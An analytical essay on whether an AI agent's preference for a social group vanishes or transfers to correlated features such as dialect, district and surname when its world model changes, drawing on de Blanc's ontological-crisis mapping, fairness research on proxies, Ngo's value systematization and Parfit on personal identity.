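# Ontology Shifts and Group Preferences: Impartiality or Proxy Rebinding

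## The two predictions and the terms they use

People and machines use categories to make decisions, and those categories can change. A preference stated in the old categories may then no longer refer to anything. AI theorists have mostly discussed this problem using goals about physical things, such as heat, diamonds or spare coins, but it can also affect a preference for one social group over another. Does the agent then stop favouring the group, or does it use other signs to keep favouring roughly the same people?

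In a hypothetical case, a program called the rescue agent decides whom to pull out of a flooded region. It gives each life saved a value of 1, plus 0.5 if the person is a "Northerner", so a boat carrying two Northerners and one other person is worth 4. Engineers then replace the agent's model of the world with a more accurate one that includes dialect, district and surname but has no category "Northerner".

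One prediction, dissolution, is that the bonus disappears with its category and the agent weighs everyone equally. The rival prediction, rebinding, is that the bonus attaches to features that correlate with the lost category. For example, people with a northern accent would now get some of the bonus that Northerners used to get.

### Ontologies and utility functions

In this literature, an ontology is the set of categories and objects an agent uses to model the world. An ontology shift replaces one such set with another, so values stated in the old terms need translating. *Science-informed normativity* (2022), an essay on how values change as knowledge improves, gives the familiar examples of fire and disease, which people once explained by spirits and curses, later by phlogiston and miasmas, and now by oxidation and bacteria. A utility function assigns each possible state of the world a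 number for how much the agent wants it. The rescue agent's utility function is defined over states that contain Northerners, and the new model has no such states.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described the difficulty with an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. Now give the agent quantum physics. Atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not mention them at all. The agent has to settle what its goal means before it can plan anything.

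One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's own sense inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the world and the agent might manipulate its readings. The rescue agent, for example, would get a bonus for hearing a northern accent through its microphone, which is already a preference for a proxy. De Blanc instead looks for a systematic map from states of the new ontology back to states of the old one.

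### Impartial towards whom, and in what respect

Dissolution is the claim that the agent becomes impartial, meaning that group membership makes no difference to how much a person's interests count in a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) draws on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account, on which it makes no sense to ask whether someone is impartial in general. A person is impartial in some respect and with regard to some group if their actions in that respect are "not influenced at all by which member(s)" of the group gain or suffer by them.

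A professor with five children sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial among her children in caring for them, and impartial among the job candidates, while still preferring her own children to other people's. A serial killer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity may be perfectly impartial about their religion. So impartiality in Gert's sense is a formal property, and some instances of it have no moral worth.

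The old rescue agent was already impartial among Northerners and among everyone else. It was partial only between the two groups. Dissolution has to mean that this distinction stops mattering for the rescue of anyone in the flood. The agent could still prefer people nearby to people far away.

### What behaviour would tell them apart

Suppose that, by the old records, nine in ten people with a northern dialect, district and surname are Northerners, and one in ten people with none of these. The simplest form of rebinding pays the bonus in proportion to the probability of membership:

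weight = 1 + 0.5 × P(Northerner | dialect, district, surname)

| Person | Old weight | After dissolution | After rebinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northerner with all three northern features | 1.5 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Northerner with none of them | 1.5 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Other person with all three | 1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Other person with none of them | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |

Among people who don't fit the usual pattern, a newcomer who picked up the accent and married into a northern surname gains a bonus that the old agent never gave, and a Northerner who left as a baby loses most of the bonus he had.

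A tester can also measure the gap by offering the agent a choice between a certain rescue of someone with no northern features and an uncertain rescue of someone with all three. The old agent would choose the uncertain rescue of a known Northerner if its chance of success were above two in three (1 ÷ 1.5). After rebinding, the agent chooses the uncertain rescue if the chance is above about 72% (1.05 ÷ 1.45). After dissolution, it always chooses the certain rescue.

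Unequal rescue rates would prove much less. If the northern district lies next to the boathouse, an agent with no group preference will save more Northerners. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who note that criteria relevant to a decision sometimes also happen to be reliable signs of group membership. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a hiring program scores the vocabulary in application letters. If education widens vocabulary and also weakens religious belief, the program will disadvantage religious applicants, even though vocabulary predicts their qualifications through education, not religion. A fair test of the rescue agent therefore holds distance, cost and chance of survival fixed, and varies only the accent, the address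 or the name.

Even then, if the new features carried no information about who is a Northerner, nobody could tell from the agent's choices among people whether it had dropped the bonus or merely couldn't apply it. The formula above would give everyone the same weight in that case, 1 plus half the Northerners' share of the population. If an informative feature were added later, the favouritism might come back.

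### Two other things the agent might do

The agent might keep the old category alongside the new ones. *Ontological crisis in humans* suggests that people routinely do this. They learn physics but go on thinking in terms of selves, other people and inert matter, and use physics only where it improves their predictions. *Science-informed normativity* mentions a more deliberate version, in which an agent accepts the new ontology but pretends to have the old one and acts on the old values, to show why we need some standard for what counts as a reasonable translation. A rescue agent of this kind would keep its list of Northerners and still give everyone on it the full 1.5, including the Northerner with no northern features, which distinguishes it from an agent that has rebound its preference.

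The agent might also have no usable value left. In *ontological crisis in humans*, a household robot collects spare change until a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics. Its utility function is defined over coins and furniture, so it throws an error when given particles, and the robot crashes. Whether this happens to the rescue agent depends on how the engineers wrote the sum. If a missing entry for "Northerner" makes the whole sum undefined, the agent cannot rank any plan and saves nobody. If the program treats a missing entry as zero, the bonus vanishes and the 1s remain. This is dissolution, but it results from a programming default rather than any discovery about human equality.

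The crashed agent passes Gert's test because nobody's identity influences what it does. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) notes that a program can likewise satisfy the paper's fairness criterion trivially, by giving everyone the same answer. Dissolution therefore needs a second condition, that the agent continues to value lives.

### What the preference was about

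The expected outcome depends on what the agent originally favoured. Its old behaviour is not enough to identify this, because "plus 0.5 for a Northerner" has at least three possible interpretations.

The preference may have been about the label. *ontological crisis in humans* observes that a person can be selfish just by treating the object labeled "SELF" in their world model differently from the others, whereas a machine that models only particles would need a detailed description of itself to be selfish. If the rescue agent's bonus depended only on such a label, the shift removes the label and dissolution is the natural expectation. *ontology identification*, an article on how to point an artificial agent at things in the world, works through a purer case. An agent wants as much diamond as possible, but its designers have defined diamond in terms of carbon atoms that are basic units of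 reality. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, the agent stops caring about nearly everything it now believes in, and acts only on the small chance that basic carbon exists after all. Similarly, a rescue agent that gave its old model one chance in a thousand would value a Northerner at an extra 0.0005, which is enough to break a tie but does little else.

Alternatively, the group was shorthand for properties that its members supposedly had. For example, the engineers may have believed that Northerners more often had first-aid training and would help to save others. If the new model lets the agent check for training directly, the bonus goes to trained people whatever their accent. If Northerners turn out to be no better trained than others, the regional pattern disappears. But if the agent cannot observe training, the accent may remain its best evidence. Weerts and colleagues describe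 a similar case, in which a car insurer lacks a direct measure of careful driving and its model may instead use part-time work, which is a stand-in for gender. From outside, this looks just like rebinding. One can tell them apart by giving the agent the direct measure and seeing whether it drops the accent.

On the remaining reading, the preference was for a particular cluster of people, and "Northerner" was only a label for them. Dialect, district and surname are then clues to who belongs to the cluster, so we should expect a competent agent to rebind. The agent would also stop using accent if it could use birth records instead, but evidence about first aid would not lead it to do so.

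The word "rebinding" has also been used for something desirable. *Ontology identification* uses "utility rebinding" for a behaviour its author wants but does not know how to specify, in which an agent that makes diamonds learns nuclear physics, concludes that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, and keeps making diamonds. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* treats warmth similarly. Heat is not a basic part of physics, but it exists at a higher level, and a person can go on valuing it. The same ability that preserves a good goal through a change of theory would also preserve favouritism.

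It also forces decisions that didn't arise under the old category. A diamond maximizer that knows about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. The rescue agent has to decide whether a child of northern parents counts if the child grew up elsewhere, and no fact in the new model determines the answer.

The people called "Northerners" might turn out not to form a cluster at all. One commenter on *ontological crisis in humans* argues that a category that proves unreal is a far harder problem than one that merely proves not to be fundamental. Phlogiston is an example of the first kind and heat of the second. If dialect, district and surname each pick out different people, "Northerner" looks more like phlogiston, and an agent that wanted to favour the cluster has none to recover. *Natural Latents* (2025) addresses the general question with mathematical conditions under which one agent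 can be sure that its concepts are a function of another's.

The essay *which values are stable under ontology* raises the worry that human values grew out of rough heuristics, which are hard to go on caring about once one understands them deeply. A commenter replies that the shift doesn't damage our values, because either the thing we valued exists in the new terms, or we valued some correlate of it that exists, or the value was a rule of thumb for reaching other things we want. But this reply can fit any result, since whatever an agent stops caring about, one can say afterwards that it was never the real value. The commenter comes close to conceding this by suggesting that robustness to ontology shifts might be what defines a value. The reply yields a prediction only if someone says before the shift what the preference was about.

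### Proxies, redundant encoding and recoverability

Research on algorithmic fairness has the best-developed vocabulary for the rebinding side. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that should not drive a decision under law or policy. A proxy is a feature that correlates with group membership and can stand in for it. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. Following Weerts and colleagues, Sharma distinguishes a simple proxy, which is a single feature, from a complex proxy, which is a set of features that reveal the group only together. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a statistical check in which a tester fits a model without the protected attribute, then adds the attribute and sees whether the weight on the suspect feature changes. In the old rescue agent's records, accent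 would seem to matter a good deal until the tester added "Northerner", when its weight would fall to zero.

Redundant encoding occurs when other features contain information about a group, so that deleting the group label does not delete the information. Hardt and colleagues give it as the reason "fairness through unawareness", the policy of ignoring protected attributes, does not work. No single feature has to reveal the group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) warns that months or years of online activity can hold a person's group membership "holographically", spread through the whole history, and that such encodings can lead to discrimination even if nobody has recognised them.

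Recoverability is how well one can predict group membership from the remaining features. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure it in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features and computing its AUC. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

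Sharma points out that average measures can miss a great deal. A rare surname that only Northerners bear doesn't help identify most Northerners, but a flexible model can use it to single out the few who have it. His test therefore looks for the most revealing value of a feature and adjusts the threshold for the size of the group. By his formula, if Northerners are half the population, a surname whose bearers are 95% Northerners is 19-to-1 evidence that a bearer is a Northerner. If Northerners are only 3% of the population, a surname whose bearers are 37% Northerners is equally strong evidence. Rebinding in the rescue agent could therefore be patchy, with some northern families keeping the whole bonus and most keeping hardly any.

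Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, how well one can recreate the attribute from a feature, from proxy use, how much the feature drives the output. Recoverability is a matter of capacity, so even high recoverability does not establish rebinding, which requires use. A modern program could probably read skin colour from a set of face photographs, but that does not mean every face-recognition system built on those photographs uses that ability to anyone's disadvantage.

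Fairness research is a helpful analogue because its experiments resemble the rescue agent's situation. They take decisions that depended on a group, delete the group from the inputs, and measure what the resulting model does. The weak point in the comparison is label bias, a group preference in the past decisions that a model learns to imitate. Ceccon and colleagues create it artificially by changing a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes in the training data to unfavourable ones. A model that learns from such records scores better in training when it reproduces the preference, using whatever features allow it to. The same is true of the rescue agent if it relearns its values from a log of its old rescues. But if the engineers carry over the rule and discard the log, nothing in the agent's training pushes it towards the accent, and the fairness results are a much weaker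 guide to what it will do.

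## Rules for carrying a preference into new categories

The rule an agent uses to restate its values in new categories largely determines whether a group preference dissolves or rebinds. The most fully worked-out rule is de Blanc's, which maps new states back to old ones. Such a map moves the rescue agent's bonus from Northerners to people with northern features. Other rules, such as deleting every term that no longer refers to anything, produce different results for the same people.

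### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc uses a simple kind of ontology, the finite state model, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading whose probability depends only on that state. For each action, a table T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a single table A gives the probability of each reading in each state. An ontology shift changes only the hidden states and leaves the agent's actions and readings the same.

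The agent has a utility function U that covers every old state but none of the new ones. De Blanc extends it to the new states with a stochastic map, φ, which gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. If a new state counts as 70% one old state and 30% another, its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those percentages. The new utility function is written U∘φ, meaning "apply φ first, then U".

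Choosing φ is the hard part. De Blanc requires that the states' labels make no difference, so φ must depend on the structure of the two models. If the models are nearly the same apart from their labels, φ should come close to matching them state for state. He therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and judges the pair by how well each model can substitute for the other. If the agent translates a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the result back, it should end up near the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction. The sensor readings should also agree, so A₀φ (what the old model predicts for a translated state) should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

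De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average penalty for expecting distribution Q when the truth is P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log [P(i) / Q(i)]

If a coin is fair and a model gives heads a 90% chance, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and infinite when Q rules out something that can happen. De Blanc treats each model's own tables as the truth and the translated tables as approximations, and looks for the two maps that make this total as small as possible:

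Σ D(T₁‖φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀‖φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

The sums run over the agent's actions. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The formula above follows the condition that the paper states in words.)

De Blanc's test case is a corridor. The agent believes it has four squares, can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and adjusted them repeatedly to lower the total. The best of ten runs matched each end to the corresponding end, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It mapped the middle square, which has no counterpart, 50.3% to the old second square and 49.6% to the old third. The right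 end therefore gets utility 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.

A goal about an inner square would have carried over less accurately. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the new second square would be worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5, although the agent never had a preference about a middle square. De Blanc observes that translating a state and then back nearly recovers the original. This holds well for the end squares, but the new middle square returns to itself only 28% of the time. He calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

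### The rescue agent's bonus under such a map

Suppose half the people in the flooded region are Northerners and half are Southerners. A northern dialect, a northern district and a northern surname each occur among 80% of Northerners and 20% of Southerners, independently within each group. The old model had two kinds of people, and the new one has eight, one for each combination of the three features.

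The obvious stochastic map gives each combination the probability that a person who has it is a Northerner. Composing the old utility with this map gives the rebinding formula, in which the bonus is proportional to that probability. This requires no training on old decisions. The map must translate every new state into some mixture of old states, so the bonus carries over to the new states in some form.

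With one feature, such as dialect, a person with the northern dialect has an 80% chance of being a Northerner and gets 0.40. Anyone else gets 0.10. The average Northerner then gets 0.34 and the average Southerner 0.16. The gap is 0.18, down from 0.50, so 36% of the favouritism remains.

With all three features, each one present multiplies the odds by four and each one absent divides them by four:

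| Northern features | Share of Northerners | Share of Southerners | Chance of being a Northerner | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 51.2% | 0.8% | 98.5% | 0.49 |
| Two | 38.4% | 9.6% | 80% | 0.40 |
| One | 9.6% | 38.4% | 20% | 0.10 |
| None | 0.8% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 0.01 |

The average Northerner now gets 0.415 and the average Southerner 0.085, which keeps 66% of the old gap. Five such features would keep 81% and ten would keep 95%. The total bonus across the population is the same in every case, because Southerners gain on average whatever Northerners lose. The shift therefore makes the favouritism less precisely targeted but doesn't reduce the total amount.

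De Blanc's own matching criterion can preserve more of the gap. A Northerner has the dialect and the district but not the surname with probability 12.8%, and a Southerner does with probability 3.2%. The sensor term of the total is higher when a map makes the observed pattern more likely, so calling a person with this pattern a Northerner outright (12.8%) does better than calling them 80% a Northerner (10.9%). If people never change their group or their features, the other terms also favor the outright label. The resulting map assigns the full 0.5 to everyone with two or three northern features and nothing to anyone else, which keeps 79% of the gap.

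### When the map cannot tell the groups apart

These figures depend on the old model having linked Northerners to northern features. Suppose instead that it contained only the facts that each person belongs to one of two equally large groups and that neighbours usually share a group. The new model contains two dialects, and neighbours usually share a dialect. De Blanc's criterion will match the dialects to the groups, but it cannot determine which dialect goes with which group, because both matchings make the same predictions and get the same total. If the search starts from random values, those values determine whether the bonus goes to the Northerners or to the group they used to be favoured over.

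This follows from the requirement that labels make no difference. The corridor avoids the problem because the agent can tell the ends apart. For the rescue agent, one sensor reading that differed between the groups, such as a stamp on a birth certificate, would break the tie. If the preference is for a bare label with no such difference behind it, the method has no basis for choosing between the groups and may favour the wrong one at full strength.

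### When a concept is sure to survive

De Blanc's method finds the best available translation, which may still be a poor one. *Natural Latents* describes when an agent can be certain of a good one. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about two observations but explain them by different hidden variables. The first agent can be sure that the second agent's variable determines its own only if its own variable meets two conditions. The first condition, mediation, is that once the variable is known, neither observation carries further information about the other. The second, redundancy, is that each observation alone is enough to reveal the variable. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions, since any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and once it is known, the details of one chunk don't help predict the details of another.

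Redundancy is provably necessary because the second agent can use one of the observations as its hidden variable. For example, it might have the concept "dialect" and use that to explain the link between dialect and district. If dialect alone doesn't reveal who is a Northerner, this agent can't recover the category.

In the example, "Northerner" meets the first condition because the features are independent within each group. It fails the second because hearing someone speak only reduces the agent's uncertainty about their group from one bit to 0.72 bits. The paper suggests grouping many observations into two large bundles. With five features in each bundle, seeing one bundle reduces the uncertainty to 0.24 bits, and the theorem then guarantees a translation that leaves at most 0.47 bits. A group reflected in many features is therefore easier to carry through a change of model, and the same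 redundancy makes it hard to delete from a data set. However, the theorem concerns only whether the agent could translate the concept, and an agent with a perfect translation of "Northerner" may attach no value to it.

### Features that come apart

Using a single probability also obscures the choice of which features should count. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) argues that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. It gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. This used to coincide with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Heart surgery made it possible for the heart to stop without the other two following, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. The paper calls this kind of separation "model splintering", or "value splintering" when it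 undermines a goal.

Stuart Armstrong's *Generalised models*, a series of posts that includes his main account of splintering, formalises the problem. A new reward function is an acceptable restatement of an old one if the two agree wherever the old model applied. The reward splinters when several natural restatements exist and they disagree about new cases. For example, if everyone with a northern dialect once lived in the northern district, a bonus for the dialect, a bonus for the district and any blend of the two would fit the agent's past equally well. These rewards conflict when a family moves south and keeps its dialect. De Blanc's approach would average over the conflict, whereas Armstrong would have the agent notice it, act cautiously and perhaps ask a person.

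Asking the person may not help if their preference has split. Armstrong's talk *"Generalised" models* gives the example of a "Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s", under the heading "Strong underdefined preferences". After Yugoslavia broke up, his loyalty could have gone to Croatia, to the other former Yugoslavs or to communists elsewhere. All three fit his earlier conduct, and he may not have known which he would choose.

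### Dropping the terms that no longer refer

Three other rules treat the same flood differently. The comparison assumes that all three northern features are available.

| Rule | Average Northerner's bonus | Average Southerner's bonus | Share of old gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability map | 0.415 | 0.085 | 66% |
| Drop the term | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Replace it with "value people" | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Keep the old list of Northerners | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

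The simplest rule is to drop the preference. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents a person's ontology as a set of features and their values as a weight on each, so that the worth of a course of events is the weighted sum of its features. In this model, deleting the feature "Northerner" also deletes its weight.

However, the answer depends on how the engineers wrote the values down. They could instead have given the agent 1.5 for each life and −0.5 for each Southerner, or 1.5 for each Northerner and 1 for each Southerner, with no entry for people in general. All three versions lead to the same decisions under the old model. If the shift removes both group categories, the first leaves every life worth 1, the second leaves every life worth 1.5, and the third leaves every life worth nothing. Suppose the agent also subtracts 1.2 per trip for the risk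 to its crew. The first version will no longer launch a boat for one person, the second will, and the third has no reason to launch a boat at all. The probability map avoids this problem because it translates the total utility of each state rather than the separate terms.

An agent that stores its values as weights could also fit new weights instead of deleting old ones. If it chose weights on dialect, district and surname to reproduce its old valuations as closely as possible, each feature would get a weight of about 0.17 and 63% of the gap would remain, nearly as much as with the exact probabilities. The same thing happens when a model learns from past decisions with the group label deleted.

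People who lose the belief that justified their values might respond in several ways. In an online discussion of the "pointers problem", which is how to direct an AI towards things that exist only in people's models of the world, one participant imagined people who justify almost everything by the happiness of their ancestors, then learn that the ancestors are no longer around to be happy or sad. They might abandon every value that depended on the ancestors and pursue the few that didn't. They might go on valuing all the same things for their own sake. They might keep the justification in a more abstract form, honouring the ancestors without believing they still exist. Or they might keep most of their values and revise the ones that ancestor worship had distorted.

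Only the first of these responses drops the preference. In the flood case, valuing the same things for their own sake means saving the same people as before without giving a reason. The more abstract justification resembles rebinding, with "northern heritage" replacing "Northerner". The last response requires judging which values the old belief had distorted, and a bonus for one's own group is an obvious candidate. Another participant proposed that an AI should work out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways those people would endorse on reflection, and then use them. This works well for tables and happiness, but with group preferences it matters a great deal whose endorsement counts, since the Northerners and the Southerners may favour different adjustments.

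### Replacing old values with a simpler one

*Value systematization* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a process that would produce impartiality for a better reason than the deletion of a term. In this process, an agent learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to the history of science, in which Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest moral example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare. Another of his examples is extending concern from oneself and the people nearby to a far wider circle.

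Ngo describes a tradeoff between simplicity, which favours fewer and broader values, and what he calls conservatism, which favours keeping the agent's existing values and goals. Utilitarians give simplicity unusual weight and accept some very counterintuitive conclusions in return. Ngo thinks that widening the moral circle requires a smaller sacrifice.

Ngo argues that one should judge a value's simplicity by the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world. By that standard, "value people" is simpler for the rescue agent than "value people like these". The first needs only the concept of people, which any rescue agent has. The second also needs a description of the cluster and the size of the bonus. This addition is small if the new model already includes the cluster, because it helps to predict how people speak and where they live. Otherwise, the agent has to spell out a formula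 over several features.

Conservatism, by contrast, favours a group rule based on the three features. As a rough illustration, suppose the agent remembers its old choices between one Northerner and one Southerner, all of which went to the Northerner. The rule "value people" doesn't predict these choices, so recording each one takes one bit. The group rule usually identifies the Northerner, so recording each choice takes only 0.18 bits on average. Each remembered choice therefore saves 0.82 bits under the group rule. If that rule takes 100 more bits to write down, about 120 remembered choices make up the difference. An agent that cared ten times as much about simplicity as about fidelity would need about 1,200. Simplicity therefore dissolves the group preference only if the agent has few old choices to respect or doesn't mind departing from them.

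An argument from Ngo would shift this balance. Suppose all but one of an agent's many values fit under a single broad value. The remaining one then looks disproportionately complicated, and discarding it would considerably simplify the whole system. The northern bonus is in this position if the rescue agent has already merged its concerns for people's health, safety and homes into "people's welfare".

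But value concretization, the process Ngo invokes for discarding it, can also make a value narrower. An AI that learned to acquire resources, and then trained only where money was the sole resource, might end up wanting only money, if that happened to be simpler. Similarly, an agent trained where nearly all Northerners had the dialect might come to favour the dialect because it is simpler than the whole cluster. Franklin and colleagues describe trained systems that took such shortcuts. One image classifier seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was actually detecting the chest drains doctors insert to treat them. Agents that learned a platform game with the coin always at the right-hand end tended to run to the right even when the researchers moved the coin. In both cases, the simpler thing to learn was a proxy rather than a broader version of the intended goal.

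Simplicity also gives no reason to stop at valuing people, since "value animals" is about as short a rule. One commenter on the essay remarked that having no values at all would be simplest.

### Caring about everyone as a means

At a more basic level, the same commenter questioned why an agent that values three things for their own sake would rewrite itself to value a fourth merely because the fourth summarizes them neatly. The agent might use the summary to save effort, but it would keep checking its plans against the original three.

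In place of systematization, the commenter describes an agent that models the world at the levels of individuals, social groups and countries. It can carry a value upwards by taking the expected value of the lower-level details given the higher-level state. This is the same operation as de Blanc's U∘φ, and it loses distinctions. "I like Bob and Alice" becomes "I like people", because a model of whole populations has no separate entries for Bob and Alice. An agent planning at that scale might work to improve the whole human economy while caring only about its two friends.

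Such an agent could look impartial. Suppose the rescue agent plans by town and cannot single out individuals. It values each life at an average of 1.35 in a town where 70% of people are Northerners, and 1.15 in a town where 30% are. If every town is half Northerners, it values every life at 1.25 and treats them all alike. But if offered a plan that saved a few more Northerners and lost the same number of Southerners, it would still accept. An agent that had come to value people regardless of group would be indifferent to that plan.

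Ngo accepts that values an agent carries upwards in this way can remain mere means, but he disagrees about what happens to the original values. In his view, finding a higher-level idea often changes the lower-level one. For example, people before Darwin had a vague notion, mixed up with theology, that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, and the theory of evolution changed what fitness meant. An agent can keep its old values as they were, but then they give no clear answer in many cases.

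The commenter replied that this conflates adding to an accurate picture with correcting a wrong one. If someone's picture of a friend is accurate, learning about the economy the friend works in, or the cells that make up the friend, gives no reason to love the friend differently. Their love changes when they discover that the picture was wrong. Ngo then narrowed his claim to agents that value simplicity, or that have an incomplete ontology and want clear preferences across a wide range of situations.

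Much of the disagreement depends on whether the new model adds a level or removes a category. An agent that learns economics but keeps the concept "Northerner" doesn't need to revise anything. The rescue agent has lost the category, so Ngo's argument is stronger there. But its new model still contains the individuals and their features, which is enough to rebuild a rough version of the bonus if the agent wants to. It is also unclear how strong the urge to systematize is. Ngo finds it weak outside morality (few people try to systematize their taste in food) and expects that AIs may do it less than people. Another commenter suggested that even in morality it is mainly a habit of educated Westerners, who picked it up from scientific thinking.

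### Keeping the old categories for valuing

The remaining rule is to keep the old model for valuing and use the new one for prediction, so that the preference never has to be translated. Wei Dai, whose 2012 essay on the forum LessWrong described the coin-collecting robot, thinks people do roughly this when they learn physics. Their everyday model treats pain as a tag attached to a person, although physics contains no such tag. Dai calls it rather clever to keep that model for valuing, since people get better predictions without having to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain. He offers this as his impression of how people ordinarily think, not as a finding.

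A rescue agent that keeps its list of Northerners must still classify people who are not on it, such as newborns and recent arrivals. If it has always recognised Northerners by dialect, district and surname, it will go on doing so. One reply to Dai's essay helps explain why. Some process already turns the world into a person's mental map, and another turns the map into a value judgement. Joining the two gives a rule for valuing the world directly. This rule has the same form as U∘φ, with the agent's old habits of recognition as φ. For newcomers, then, keeping the old category and rebinding to its proxies can give the same result.

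Dai's remarks on religion suggest how a category might disappear with less disruption. He doubts that losing faith in God is a severe ontological crisis, because a world of gods, people and matter is so similar to a world of people and matter, which is the same model with the number of gods set to zero. Setting the number of Northerners to zero and letting the bonus lapse would be different. A believer who concludes that there are no gods has no god left to be devoted to, but the people who used to be called Northerners still exist and are still in the water.

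Dai also doesn't expect the human habit to last. He doubts it can cope with a future in which many people have unusual kinds of minds, run as huge numbers of copies, or merge into groups without clear boundaries. "Person" might then become as hard to apply as "Northerner". Derek Parfit's work on personal identity raises the same possibility without any new technology. An impartial agent would also need a translation rule to decide, for example, whether a thousand copies of one Southerner are a thousand lives or one.

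## Philosophical arguments that a truer picture makes values impartial

An agent whose program treats a missing entry as zero becomes impartial by accident. Some philosophers have argued that impartiality can also be the reasonable response to a discovery, for example that there is less to being a particular person than we thought, that evolution explains our loyalties, or that races are not natural kinds. If they are right, an agent with a more accurate ontology has no good reason for its old favouritism, even if it could rebuild that favouritism from other features.

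### Parfit on what separates people

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that most of us have a false picture of what we are. We believe that remaining the same person is a deep fact, beyond having the same body and a continuous mental life, and that any future person must be either us or someone else. Parfit instead defends reductionism, the view that a person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of physical and mental events, with no further fact such as a soul.

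He supports this with imagined operations. In one, a surgeon replaces some of a patient's cells with those of Greta Garbo. If the surgeon replaces only a few, the patient has clearly survived, and if all of them, only Garbo is left. If survival were a deep, all-or-nothing fact, a handful of cells somewhere in between would have to make the difference between life and death. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range, "Will that be me?" is an empty question. The patient could know everything that will happen and still have no answer. We already think this way about a political party that splits into two rivals, since we don't suppose there is a hidden fact about which is the original.

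In another case, a surgeon transplants the two halves of a patient's brain into two bodies, and both people who wake up have the patient's memories and character. They can't both be the patient, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. But the patient has lost nothing that makes ordinary survival worth wanting. Parfit infers that we should care about Relation R rather than identity. Relation R consists of psychological connectedness (direct links such as memories and intentions) and continuity (overlapping chains of such links).

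The route from here to impartiality is roughly this:

1. A person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological connections.
2. If one fact consists only in certain others, only those others can matter in themselves.
3. So identity does not matter in itself, but the connections may.
4. The connections come in degrees. They weaken over a long life, and faint versions of them hold between different people, as when one person's advice shapes what another does.
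5. So the line between one life and another is less deep than it seemed, and we have less reason to give our own interests special weight.

Parfit reports that he became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about the lives of others. He says his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and then the walls disappeared.

### Johnston's reply

Mark Johnston objected in "Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves" (1997) that ordinary self-concern never rested on a deep fact, so it survives if there is no such fact. People plan for their old age without first deciding whether they have souls. Johnston calls the general position minimalism. As Steuwer (2020) explains in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, our practices may suggest a metaphysical picture, but their justification doesn't depend on whether it is true.

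*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* explains that Johnston also attacks the principle that only the underlying facts can matter. If every fact consists in facts about particles, and no particle matters in itself, then by this principle nothing matters, including suffering. Johnston thinks it more reasonable to reject the principle and accept that a whole can have value its parts lack. For example, a painting can matter for its own sake even if its paint and canvas do not.

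Parfit answered in 1995 by limiting the principle to cases where the connection is a matter of concepts. If we know that a small group of trees is growing on a hill, we learn nothing new by being told there is a copse there. Similarly, he argued, if you knew every physical and mental connection between you and someone living in ten years' time, an oracle who added "you will survive" would tell you nothing new. Facts about particles are different, because someone who knew only those would still have to learn chemistry, biology and psychology. Johnston replied that reductionism isn't a truth about concepts, because Parfit himself had said that strong evidence of reincarnation would have supported the rival view. The question is therefore partly empirical, Johnston argued, and the limited principle doesn't apply.

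*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* concedes this exchange to Johnston and defends a more radical view, that wholes made of parts do not ultimately exist and "person" is a useful convention, like "heap". Feelings such as pain do exist, and pain is bad. A special duty to a friend requires a real friend, so it disappears. The reason to reduce suffering remains, whoever's suffering it is. But this view still allows any convention that does enough good. People who identify with their future selves save for retirement and avoid needless risks, so the convention of personhood stays. The same test could justify a convention of looking after one's neighbours first, if that reduced suffering overall.

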